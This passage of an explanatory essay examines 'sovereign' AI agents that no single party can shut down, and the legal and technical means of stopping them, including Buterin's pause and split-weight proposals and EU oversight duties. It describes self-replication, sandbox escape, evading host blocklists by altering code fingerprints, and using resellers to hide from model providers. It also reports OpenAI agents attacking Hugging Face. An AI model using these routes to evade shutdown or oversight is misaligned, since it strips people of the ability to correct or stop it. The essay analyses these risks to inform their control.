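The third technology is a network of independent computer owners who rent out their machines for digital tokens. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) calls this "permissionless compute" because any person or smart contract can buy it without an account or the consent of a company or government.

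A host can still shut down its own machine, but that ends the agent only if the agent cannot resume elsewhere. If it can, one host's refusal to run it achieves little unless the other hosts refuse too.

Blockchains are similarly hard for one person to overrule. In 2016 an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), halting that one contract required a contested change to the whole network. The change took about a month, and some users rejected it and still run the old version of the ledger.

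### Why people build them

Suppose fifty people each put $200 into an agent that trades on their behalf. If the developer holds the agent's keys, he can take the $10,000 or secretly change the program to buy a coin he owns. If a sealed chip holds the keys and attests to which program is running, the investors don't have to trust him not to do either.

The danger is realistic. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) examine shared investment programs of this kind in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group spanning several universities. An insider who knows a program's secret strategy can profit from its trades at the other investors' expense. Publishing the strategy would let others copy it, so the researchers suggest running it in a sealed chip and adding some randomness to its trades.

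Builders also want a service that no company can withdraw. Qu, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) that a platform can suspend an agent's account, slow its access or change its terms. Users also lose access when a company suspends a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) gives another reason for using a blockchain. Agents have no legal status or identity documents, so they can't open accounts in their own names, but on a blockchain they need only a pair of keys. This is less persuasive for an agent with a principal, who can open an account for it, as Robinhood's customers already do. It matters mainly for an agent that is meant to have no principal.

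Qu and colleagues expect some people to release agents that nobody can switch off as open-ended experiments, and compare these experiments with the early days of Bitcoin and the World Wide Web. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, people mostly release such agents to make money. It describes a principal who keeps the owner keys, sets the goal and takes the surplus, so somebody may have more power over a "sovereign" agent than the name suggests.

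The reasons to do with users are good reasons to stop a developer from stealing money or tampering with the program, but much weaker reasons to stop anyone from pausing the agent.

### Degrees of sovereignty

Hu and Rong call an agent "sovereign" to the extent that no single party can end its operation. They don't mean that it has a right to exist or to rule. Sovereignty is also different from autonomy, since OpenAI could stop its highly autonomous test agents, while a simple program with rigid rules could be almost impossible to stop.

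They use *infrastructural hardness* to mean how strongly the technical systems an agent runs on resist intervention. It depends on how many independent computers run the agent, whether the agent alone controls its keys, whether one party can change the rules or the code, and whether the agent could still fund itself if a supplier stopped serving it. The table applies this scale to their three examples and to Automaton, a later project from the company Conway Research.

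| Agent | What resists intervention | Where somebody can intervene | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | Its own cryptocurrency wallet | Conway's servers and commercial models | Low |
| Truth Terminal | Cryptocurrency holdings | Its account on X | Low to middle |
| Freysa | Decisions about a prize fund | Almost everything else | High, but only for the fund |
| Spore.fun | Sealed keys, independent hosts and smart contracts | Its income and the networks it runs on | Near the top |

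Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the AI researcher Andy Ayrey started as performance art. It posted on X, where it asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters then launched a *memecoin*, a token with little purpose beyond speculation, whose total value briefly reached $1 billion. X could have suspended the account at any time, which would have taken away the agent's audience but not its money.

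Freysa was a game in which people tried to talk an AI into releasing a prize fund. Humans could change its decisions about the money only by persuading it. It is a useful example because the AI was independent in just one task and the players knew the rules.

Spore.fun is an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and can create new agents. Hu and Rong place it near the maximum because even its developers can't shut down the agents or access their keys after launch.

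This section includes Automaton based on the project's own description, Conway Research's *Automaton*, which presents the software as a "sovereign" agent that can earn money, rewrite its code and copy itself. But the agents run on Conway Cloud and use models such as Claude and GPT, and an agent's creator has the right to inspect every change the agent makes to itself.

The scale needs careful reading because an agent's strengths in different places do not simply add up. A sealed key does not help an agent whose only income comes from one social media account. It is more useful to know which single failure would stop the agent than to count its strengths.

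### Who answers for the agent

Suppose the fifty members' trading agent starts promoting a fraudulent coin. The developer says he lost control of it at launch. The host says it could not see inside the chip. The blockchain's maintainers say they process every valid transaction, and the agent's token holders say they only invested. Nobody can sue the agent, because the law doesn't treat it as a person.

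Hu and Rong call this *diffused accountability*. Each party has a respectable reason for not supervising the others, and they conclude that responsibility "systematically evaporates" from layer to layer. They add that older accounts of responsibility gaps usually assumed somebody could still switch the machine off, even if it was unclear whom to blame.

That conclusion is too strong for an agent with a known developer. Under the tracing condition, a developer who knowingly launches an agent without an off switch is responsible for that choice, just as the drunk driver is responsible for drinking. It would be odd if giving up control also excused the developer from the consequences.

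The gap exists when the developer is anonymous. It grows when agents create other agents, because the original developer may have been unable to foresee what a distant copy would do. Even when the responsible person is easy to find, blaming them does not stop the agent. Human control normally includes both someone to hold responsible and someone who can intervene, but a sovereign agent may have only the first.

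### How self-sufficient they have been

People have built agents that are hard for any one party to override. Nobody has yet built one that meets Qu and colleagues' full definition, which requires an agent to fund itself, survive the loss of its hosts and adapt to new conditions without human help. Qu and colleagues found that most existing examples depend on issuing memecoins. An agent funded this way still needs many people willing to speculate on it.

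Automaton's agents are presented as independent, under the motto "If it cannot pay, it stops existing", but early on the project's creator, Sigil Wen, was paying for their server credit. *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course* (Nancy, 2026) reports that more than 18,000 agents registered within days of the launch in February. In *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (TBPN Digest, 2026), Wen said that he was loading $1,000 of credit at a time, that agents used it up within minutes, and that he had reached the limit on his own credit cards.

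Wen expected most of the agents to fail and a few to do very well. He said little about which ones made a profit, arguing that a successful agent would not advertise its method. That may be true, but it means outsiders cannot tell a successful agent that keeps its method secret from one that has failed.

An agent breaks even when its expected income covers its costs for models, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's report that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. If the blogging agent ran this model all week, it would spend about $168 and have about $32 left for everything else. The two examples are separate, and a platform could end the income by banning mass-produced posts, but breaking even seems plausible.

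Harder work would pay better, but in late 2025 the best agent in the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Today's models are far stronger, and services such as Cloudflare's make it easier to pay and charge agents, so the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to what an agent could earn now. There is still no public example of an agent that has supported itself for months by doing useful work.

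### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin answered Wen's announcement with "Bro, this is wrong." He wrote that "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs is not a good thing", according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026).

He uses "feedback distance" to mean how far an AI system's behaviour is from the people who could notice a problem and correct it. The traveller in the earlier examples sees a bad booking and tells her agent to change it, perhaps within a minute. An agent constrained only by its bank balance is corrected when customers stop paying. If it harms people who are not its customers, it may never be corrected.

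For now, Buterin expects the result to be "slop" that solves nobody's problems. He thinks the same approach would maximise the risk of an irreversible disaster for humanity once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports a further complaint that Automaton was presented as sovereign while depending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

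His two complaints conflict. The agents' dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic makes the claim of sovereignty false, but it also means that those companies could cut the agents off. If Wen removed that dependence, the feedback problem would get worse.

Others in the cryptocurrency business defended the project. Nancy quotes Wei Dai, a research partner at the investment firm 1kx, who thinks telling people what not to build is futile and would rather shape the platforms that sovereign agents run on. Nader Dabit, formerly of Eigen Labs, wants more experiments of this kind and would let bad ideas fail on their own. Dabit's approach works for an agent that runs out of money, but it is a poor safeguard against a harmful agent that makes a profit.

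Wen argues that building the technology in the open is safer than letting it develop in secret. Openness lets outsiders find faults, but it also lets anyone copy the code and remove its restrictions before launch, including the rule that an agent must accept its own end rather than harm a human.

Buterin's own work shows how hard it is to protect people's transactions from being blocked without also protecting those of agents. On the day he criticised Wen, he also promoted FOCIL, a planned change to Ethereum that would make it much harder to block anybody's transactions. At present, a transaction can get stuck if the party assembling the next batch refuses to include it. Under FOCIL, combined with a second upgrade, any of 17 randomly chosen participants could get it included. This would protect a sovereign agent just as it would protect a dissident whose payments a government wanted to stop.

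### The IC3 warning

In the June 2026 IC3 survey, Allen and colleagues named the danger *unstoppable autonomous agents*. Somebody could launch such an agent on purpose, they write, perhaps with bad intentions, or an agent built for ordinary work could escape its sandbox and copy itself. They fear that it could gather resources and protect itself to further whatever goal it had, and that it could do harm even if its original purpose was harmless.

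The warning is somewhat more credible because several of its authors work for blockchain companies and have no obvious interest in alarming people about blockchains. But it describes what could happen and doesn't report any harmful agent already operating. Allen and colleagues leave open which of the threats are realistic, and they treat how to detect and shut down such agents as an open research question.

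Part of their evidence is already out of date. They wrote that models could copy themselves on the machine they were running on but could not yet spread to other machines unaided, partly because the models struggled with identity checks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can now break into other machines and copy themselves onto them, although the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously in its tests.

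Decentralised computing removes the identity checks that used to get in the way of an agent that pays for computing power. It matters less to an agent that steals what it needs, so banning networks of anonymous hosts would reduce the risk without eliminating it.

A bad reputation would also come too late to prevent harm. Allen and colleagues prefer limits that take effect while the agent is running, though a malicious developer would leave them out. These limits include spending caps and *circuit breakers*, which suspend an agent's permissions when it spends unusually fast.

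### What can still stop such an agent

Every agent can be stopped by someone, because each depends on rules, money, machines and a model. The ways of stopping one differ in who can use them and in how much of the agent's promised independence they take away.

| Means | Who holds it | Effect on the agent's independence |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The developer, before launch | None until the date arrives |
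| Shared emergency keys | Several trustees | The agent depends on the trustees, but on no one of them if several must agree |
| Paid computing | Hosts, customers and donors | The agent must keep earning or live on savings |
| Access to a model | The company that hosts the model | Very little remains, unless the agent can switch models |
| Legal orders to hosts | Courts and police | Depends on how many hosts they can find and reach |
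| Change to the blockchain | Most of its users, acting together | Intact except in an extreme emergency |

**Expiry dates.** Hu and Rong suggest putting limits into agents and contracts before launch, because intervening later is so difficult. One simple limit is an expiry date. The contract could stop releasing money after 30 days unless the fifty members voted to renew it, so the agent would end if people did nothing. This would give the developer no power to steal the money. But the agent could do harm for up to 30 days, and the expiry date would work only if the agent couldn't rewrite the contract or move its savings elsewhere before the deadline.

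**Shared emergency keys.** Five trustees could each hold a key to the agent's contract. Requiring more of them to agree gives better protection from abuse but slows the response. Suppose each trustee independently has an 80% chance of being reachable within an hour and a 5% chance of misusing the power.

| Trustees who must agree | Chance that enough are reachable | Chance that enough would misuse the power |
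|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 3 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.00003% |

Different decisions could require different numbers of trustees. Any single trustee could pause the agent for a day, three could extend the pause or replace the program, and none could take the money. This would preserve most of what users want from a sovereign agent, and a wrongful pause would be short. It would not satisfy someone who wants an agent that nobody can stop, and a government or a criminal might pressure the trustees.

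An agent that can't pay for its computing will stop, but if it has savings, cutting off its income could take years to work. The $50,000 that Andreessen gave to Truth Terminal would keep an agent that costs $1 an hour, or $168 a week, running for more than five years. Freezing the agent's savings would work faster. Allen and colleagues note that the issuers of the two main stablecoins freeze tokens when sanctions require it, but they can't freeze Bitcoin.

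An agent with many copies survives if it starts new ones faster than existing ones are shut down. Suppose it has ten copies and hosts remove four a day. If it can afford three new ones a day, it will be gone in ten days, but if it can afford five, the number of copies will grow. Raising the price of computing for unidentified buyers could therefore matter as much as finding existing copies.

OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could refuse to serve an agent that relies on their models, and within seconds it might be unable to do anything useful. But they would first have to recognise the agent. Qu and colleagues list resellers that accept cryptocurrency, and if an agent buys access through one of them, the provider may see only the reseller's account. An agent that runs an open-weight model on a rented machine avoids this control altogether, though it would probably be less capable.

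**Legal action against hosts.** Every host is a physical machine in some country, and its owner is easier to find than an anonymous developer. Hu and Rong argue that hosts can't obey an order about a program they can't see. But hosts could obey a cruder order, like one to stop running any sealed program whose code fingerprint is on a list. A small change to the program would give it a new fingerprint and so evade the list, but users who trusted the old version would then have reason to be suspicious.

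American and Dutch prosecutors have already tested how far the law reaches into such systems by pursuing people behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Allen and colleagues explain that the legal question is whether keeping the service going amounts to running a regulated business, not who first wrote its smart contracts. If nobody directs an agent, its hosts may be the only people a court can act against.

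An order against one host would achieve little if the agent could move to a country that ignored the order. An order against every sealed program on a network would be harder to escape, but it would also cut off any hospital or savings club renting the same machines for a lawful purpose.

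## Buterin's programme of defensive technology

An order to shut down every sealed program would stop some harmful agents and many useful ones. A society could also make itself harder to attack, so that it relies less on being able to stop agents. Vitalik Buterin has argued since 2023 that people can shift the balance between attack and defence by choosing which technologies to build. He calls this approach *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, where the "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "differential". The same idea motivates his sandboxed home computer and his objection to self-funding agents.

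### Choosing what to build

Buterin wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023) in response to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay would be very harmful. But he thinks the direction of progress matters as much as its speed. Some inventions reduce the harm that others can do, and companies that pursue profit will not automatically build those first.

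Buterin's *d/acc: one year later* (2025) explains why the defence should also be decentralised. Medieval peasants who sheltered in a lord's castle became dependent on the lord. Buterin prefers defence like that of democratic Switzerland, which did not put a small elite in charge of deciding what was right for everyone. He lists the year's progress as including work on indoor air, zero-knowledge proofs in government IDs, and Community Notes, which the social network X uses to correct misleading posts.

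Cleaner indoor air is his clearest example from biosecurity. If each person with a new virus infects three others, one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (3¹⁰). If filters and ultraviolet lamps prevented half of those infections, there would be about 58 new cases in the tenth round (1.5¹⁰). If they prevented 70%, each person would infect 0.9 others on average and the outbreak would die out. Filters work against viruses that nobody has identified yet and are almost useless to an attacker.

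Zero-knowledge proofs can do something similar for cybersecurity. A website that has to check its visitors' ages may store scans of their passports, and a hacker who breaks in can steal them all. If visitors can prove from a government ID that they are over 18 without revealing anything else, the website doesn't need to store scans. The government still issues the IDs, so only the checking is decentralised.

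Community Notes is an example from information. Volunteers write corrections and rate one another's, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, the software explains each rating like this:

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. If one camp rates a note 1 and the other rates it 0, a viewpoint of 0.5 for the note explains both scores, so its helpfulness is zero. If both camps rate a note 1, its viewpoint is zero and its helpfulness is 0.5. A large group therefore can't get a note published just by voting together. X runs the system and could change it, but it publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

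Defences like these are often underfunded. An office owner who installs filters pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to the workers' families and fellow bus passengers. This helps explain why public goods funding was one of the three main subjects of the 2025 essay, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025).

### When defenders have AI too

Air filters and correction notes may seem like weak defences against an AI system far more capable than any human. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the essayist Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which such systems appear within a few years. In one of its two endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

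Buterin answered in July with *My response to AI 2027*. He pointed out that the leading AI in the scenario acquires immense powers while everybody else's defences stay roughly the same. In the same scenario, AI has cured most diseases by then, so people should also be much better at detecting and blocking a virus. Programmers could use AI to find flaws in their code, and people could run a model on their own computers to warn them when another AI was manipulating them.

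His reply depends on how far the defenders' AI lags behind the attacker's. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth is faster than exponential, even a small lead widens. The table shows what this would mean for a defender who is always three months behind, assuming capability is a single number that doubles at regular intervals.

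| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1.4 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

A defender might cope with the first of these gaps but probably not with the last. In Buterin's worst case, whoever makes one big discovery quickly makes all the others and takes over. Defensive technology would then need help from something that slows the leader down.

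### Chips that need permission to run

Buterin's first recommendation in *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025) was to make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he would add a "soft pause", which ChainCatcher describes as a way to cut the world's computing power by 90–99%. He thought a year or two of this at a critical moment could give people time to prepare.

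The scheme would use digital signatures:

1. Manufacturers put a small security chip in industrial AI hardware, but not in laptops or phones.
2. Once a week, three international bodies each sign a message that lets the hardware keep running. At least one of them has no military ties.
3. The security chip checks for all three signatures and stops the machine if any is missing.
4. Every machine needs the same message, so the three bodies can't keep one company running while they stop another.

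Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop nearly all large-scale AI. A training run that would take three months on all the world's hardware would take 30 months with 10% of it left, and 25 years with 1%. Hosted agents such as Claude Code would presumably stop too, because they run on the same kind of machines, but an OpenClaw agent using a small model on a laptop would keep running.

A weekly signature is too slow to stop a particular attack. The attack on Hugging Face took three days, and the last signature might have remained valid for most of another week. The proposal is a way to slow the whole field, so it would complement an operator's off switch.

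The power to stop every machine creates a risk of blackmail. A government that controlled one of the three bodies could threaten to withhold that body's signature unless other countries made concessions. Because the message is the same for every machine, carrying out the threat would also shut down the government's own data centres. That would deter the United States or China much more than a country with little AI of its own.

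Accidental shutdowns could be just as disruptive. If each body had a 0.5% chance of failing to sign in any given week because of a strike or computer fault, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be about 54%. A grace period of a few days would prevent most of these shutdowns but would also delay a deliberate pause.

The owner of the hardware would have a strong motive to defeat the security chip, and the TEE.fail attack showed that people with physical access to a machine can get around a sealed chip's protections. Buterin suggests random inspections. Given the December warnings about encryption, the bodies would also need a post-quantum signature scheme, since anyone who could forge their weekly message could ignore a pause.

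In normal times the scheme would barely reduce capability, because checking three signatures a week takes almost no computing. A pause would do severe harm by interrupting medical research and every business that relies on hosted AI. Buterin's own estimate of the harm from delay is a reason to pause only in an emergency.

### A model divided between countries

In November 2026 Buterin suggested a different kind of shared control, which he called a "transparent sandbox". According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), a model's weights (its trained parameters) would be physically split across jurisdictions so that no organisation could easily control all of them. The article does not explain the mechanism, so the following account of how such a system might work is an inference.

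A language model produces each token by passing data through a long series of layers, each with its own weights. Operators in three countries could each hold a third of the layers. For each token, the data would have to pass through all three countries in order and then return to the start. Any operator could stop the model within a second by switching off its own servers, and a thief who stole one operator's layers could do little with them.

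Distance would limit the speed. A loop from Washington to Zurich to Singapore and back is about 32,500 km. Light in an optical fibre covers roughly 200,000 km a second, so each token would take at least 0.16 seconds, and a user would get at most about six tokens a second. Buterin regards anything under 50 tokens a second as too slow for his own work. A loop through Zurich, Paris and Brussels is about 1,250 km, which would allow up to 160 tokens a second, ignoring computation time. But those three governments are more likely to make the same decision or give in to the same pressure.

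The operators could serve many users at once, so the total output might still be high. Software that guesses several tokens per trip would also help. Training a model this way would be much harder, because training moves far more data between the parts. If one company trained the model in its own data centre and divided it afterwards, everyone would have to trust it to delete the original.

One government could also abuse its veto by refusing to serve another country's citizens. Giving each country two of the three parts would prevent this, because any two countries would then have a complete model between them. It would also let two countries run the model secretly without the third.

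"Transparent" suggests that outsiders could see how people were using the model, though that too is an inference. This visibility would matter because splitting the weights does not stop a harmful request if none of the three operators notices it.

| | Chips that need signatures | Split weights |
|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Nearly all large-scale AI | One model |
| Who can stop it | Any of three international bodies | Any country with a part that the others lack |
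| How fast | Up to a week | Almost at once |
| Main risk of abuse | Threats to stop everyone | Refusing service, or secretly assembling a full copy |
| Cost in normal use | Very small | Slower answers and much harder training |

The sandbox may not be Buterin's first choice. The outline of *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) lists a section on what he would do about safety if he were more convinced that superintelligence is near and more opposed to open-weight models. The sandbox probably belongs in that section, as a proposal for people who hold those views.

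### Alexander's case for a lead

Buterin wrote that essay to answer Scott Alexander. They disagree about what a company should do if it believes AI could destroy the world. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) divides the options into two groups.

Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades, and Alexander wants people to work as hard as they can for it. Plan C applies if that fails and companies keep racing. The companies that take *alignment* (making AI pursue the goals people intend) seriously would try to lead. Just before AI became superintelligent, they would agree to pause together and "burn the lead" on alignment research. They would release their system at the last moment before a less careful competitor caught up.

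The timing matters because the researchers could use nearly superintelligent AI to help them. Alexander calls the plan dangerous and says it would require getting many subtle things right, but he finds it hard to think of a better one if governments don't agree to a pause in time.

Suppose company A is in front, company B is four months behind it and careless company C is six months behind. A can pause for four months before B overtakes it, or for six months before C does if B pauses too. Persuading B to take alignment seriously therefore gives A two more months, as much as it would gain by extending its lead over both companies by two months.

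Alexander objects to a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). By his definition, its supporters say that a careful company must stop even if others will carry on, that its worried employees should resign even if they work on alignment, and that a careful country should restrict AI on its own. He thinks this gives up the chance to carry out Plan C well while making Plan A little or no more likely.

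### Whether the lead feeds the race

Buterin thinks Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate the world with AI, even though its supporters are thoughtful and well-meaning. Both plans rest on the argument that AI is dangerous, that we are the good side, and that we should therefore build it first. He has only "medium confidence" in his whole argument.

He bases his criticism on an older essay by Alexander distinguishing symmetric from asymmetric weapons. A punch is symmetric because it works equally well for either side, whereas honest debate is asymmetric because it favours whoever has the better evidence. A lead in AI is symmetric, since a careless or tyrannical company could use it as effectively as a responsible one, while an air filter is closer to asymmetric.

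EconoTimes reports that Buterin predicts a problem if several laboratories adopted the plan: each might see faster work or weaker safeguards elsewhere as a threat and speed up, even though all of them claimed to be protecting the public. Laboratories would also have a reason to be secretive, because they would need to stay ahead. He doubts that people outside the leading countries would share the benefits, since the laboratories' plans for distributing wealth focus on their own nations and people elsewhere could not enforce a claim.

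This objection applies even if Plan C works. A laboratory's leaders might understand their system perfectly and accept responsibility for it, which would satisfy the tracing condition, but everyone else would still live with decisions they could not see or reverse. In polls that Buterin ran on three platforms in 2023, respondents strongly preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to letting anyone monopolise it. The people who answer his polls are probably more suspicious of central power than most.

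In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander replies that he wants a mutual pause first and an agreement between careful companies second. He accepts that they may fail to agree, but denies that the better side should then surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

Pace offers a different comparison, in which a drug cartel is preparing to overthrow the Mexican government. Citizens respond by raising their own army to seize power first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. If the government defeats the cartel, it should presumably arrest the citizens' army too.

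The two comparisons differ mainly in what happens if the better side wins. Ukraine's weapons are unlikely to turn on Ukraine, but a superintelligent AI might turn on its maker, so the value of a careful company's victory depends on how much safer its AI would be.

### What the choice turns on

Some invented numbers show how much depends on that. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a global pause, 20% if a careful company carries out Plan C and 30% if only careless companies are left in the race. While the careful company keeps building, the chance of a global pause is 10%. The overall risk is then:

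0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%

If the company stops and the chance of a pause becomes *q*, the risk is 5% × *q* + 30% × (1 − *q*), which equals 18.5% when *q* is 46%. To be worthwhile, stopping would have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 46%, which seems a lot to ask of one company. But if Plan C carries a risk of 28% instead of 20%, stopping only has to raise the chance to about 17%.

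There is reason to think Plan C would be closer to the second case. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) argues that Anthropic is following a version of the plan and would probably have less than a month's lead to use up. Even with strong AI to help, that is very little time to solve a problem researchers have worked on for decades. CA23 also grants that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, so the company may do some good without a long lead.

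Building a lead can also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Suppose it would arrive in 24 months if careful companies did not hurry. One of them races and gets there in 15 months, which pushes its rivals to get there in 21. It gains six months for alignment research with an advanced AI, but the world loses three months overall. Alexander could reasonably say the six months are worth more, because the AI would do much of the research. The three months matter more to someone waiting for new laws or air filters.

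Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen, and that the world should prepare for both plans. He disagrees that resignations hurt. He thinks people who quit and raise the alarm clearly draw attention to the danger, and that moderate versions of SURA may even help Plan C.

A company also has choices between racing and giving up. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) recommends that one company stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. In the example above, a one-month trial would use up a quarter of company A's lead over company B. Irving warns that deciding whether to resume would be difficult, because the evidence of the pause's influence on others would be ambiguous. His proposal still seems better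 than either extreme, since it tests whether others are willing to stop.

These numbers don't account for Buterin's worry about power. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about Plan C if only one of them would count a world run by a single well-meaning laboratory as a success.

### Open-weight models

Buterin would rather reduce the leaders' advantage. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his view that open-weight models do this while giving more people access to defensive tools. He sympathises with the Chinese laboratories that publish many of these models. Critics call the laboratories "distillation attackers", a reference to training a model on the answers of a stronger one, but Buterin finds the label hard to take seriously.

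Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, which supports the point about defence. A country with its own copy of a good model can also keep using it if a foreign government orders the supplier to cut off access, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

However, nobody can recall an open-weight model. A company can block requests for pathogen designs, or withdraw the model, the same day it discovers that its hosted model can produce them. If it has published the weights, copies will remain on computers worldwide, and people with modest skills can train the safeguards out of them.

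The danger depends partly on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Companies also use unreleased models, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the gap may be larger than a comparison with public products suggests.

The gap gives defenders a limited head start. Suppose open models are six months behind closed ones, and in January a closed model becomes able to find a new type of flaw in hospital software. Anyone could do the same with an open model by July. Software makers have six months to fix the flaw if the closed model's owner gives them access or warns them. A hospital that installs updates once a year may still be exposed.

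A larger gap would give defenders more time but make everyone more dependent on a few companies. With no gap, criminals and defenders would get each new ability on the same day. A delay of several months, with early access for the people who maintain important software, is a reasonable compromise for cybersecurity. It is probably too short for biology, because a software fix can reach millions of machines overnight, whereas vaccines take months to make and filters take years to install.

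Buterin's programme is fairly consistent here. If people can't recall a model, they need defences that work no matter who runs it. But laboratories are publishing stronger models now, before most of the defences exist.

Open weights also weaken his other two proposals. Splitting a model between countries is pointless if anyone can download an equally good one. A pause on industrial chips would leave existing open models running on home computers, though it would slow the training of better ones.

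### Where the defences could fail

Attackers may gain more from AI than defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to guard against them all, and a program that finds flaws is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them. Buterin answers that developers can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and that each repair helps every user. This is persuasive for a web browser that updates itself, but much less so for an old machine in a water plant whose manufacturer has gone out of business, because an attacker with a new tool can take their time studying it.

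A superintelligent AI might also avoid the defended routes. It would not need a virus or a stolen password if people had willingly put it in charge of companies, factories and weapons because it ran them better. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* deals well with a sudden attack by one AI on a world full of others, but offers less on a gradual handover in which each step looks sensible. Advice from a personal AI could help people notice what was happening, but only if that AI neither shared the faults of the system it was meant to watch nor cooperated with it.

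Even good defences may arrive too late. Buterin writes that some people expect AI capable of destroying the world to arrive in less than three years, and that society's infrastructure will need much longer to adapt. If a country fitted clean-air equipment in 4% of its buildings each year, it would cover 12% in three years, and a two-year pause in AI development would give it time to reach 20%. AI could speed up the design of the equipment, but people would still have to install it.

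The chips meant to provide the pause would also take time to spread. Suppose every new AI chip required the weekly signatures from tomorrow, and the world's total computing power doubled each year. The old chips would still supply half of that power after one year and an eighth after three, so the three bodies would be able to stop 90% of it only after about three years and four months. To pause sooner, governments would have to order the owners of existing data centres to switch off their machines.

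## Legal duties of human oversight

Governments can also pass laws requiring that a person be able to stop an agent. The European Union has gone furthest with Article 14 of its AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. The US government has so far relied on promises from AI companies.

The Act gives most duties to two parties. The *provider* develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, "whether for payment or free of charge" (definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*). The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. A company that rents a hosted agent is a deployer and also the agent's principal.

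### What an overseer must be able to do

Suppose an employer uses an agent to read 400 job applications, rank them and e-mail rejections to 340 people. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the agent so that the employee overseeing it can do the following:

1. **Understand and monitor it.** She should know what the agent is bad at and be able to notice, for example, that it is rejecting everyone with a foreign degree.
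2. **Stay aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.
3. **Interpret its output.** A score of 70 might be a rank among the applicants and not a 70% chance of doing the job well.
4. **Override it.** She can ignore the ranking, reverse a rejection or decide not to use the agent at all.
5. **Stop it**, with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

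The person overseeing the system does not have to approve every step. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, and the provider can either build them in or tell the deployer which ones to use.

Stopping an agent and reversing its actions is harder than doing the same with a program that only gives advice. Once a recruitment agent has e-mailed rejections, a stop button can't recall them, so a sensible provider would wait a day before sending them. Making sure an agent stops in a safe state also takes some planning. Stopping the recruitment agent halfway leaves some applicants waiting for an answer, but stopping a repair agent while it is changing a network switch's settings could cause the outage it was meant to prevent.

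The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of the five because it covers only awareness of the bias. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, people refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, and they would probably have started clicking past a warning about over-reliance too.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this rule for police and border authorities, whose mistakes may deprive someone of their freedom.

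According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requirement is similar to the tracing condition, because the same person needs the knowledge to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to present a risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

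Article 14 requires oversight by "natural persons", so an automatic check or a network of AI checkers could help a human overseer but not replace one. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) similarly argue that people should lead the auditing of agents, and warn that adding layers of automated controllers gradually excludes people. They also accept that manual checks can't keep up with machines. Software will therefore have to select most of the cases that people see, and overseers will need a way to check what it leaves out, such as reviewing a random sample of the rest.

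### Which agents the law covers

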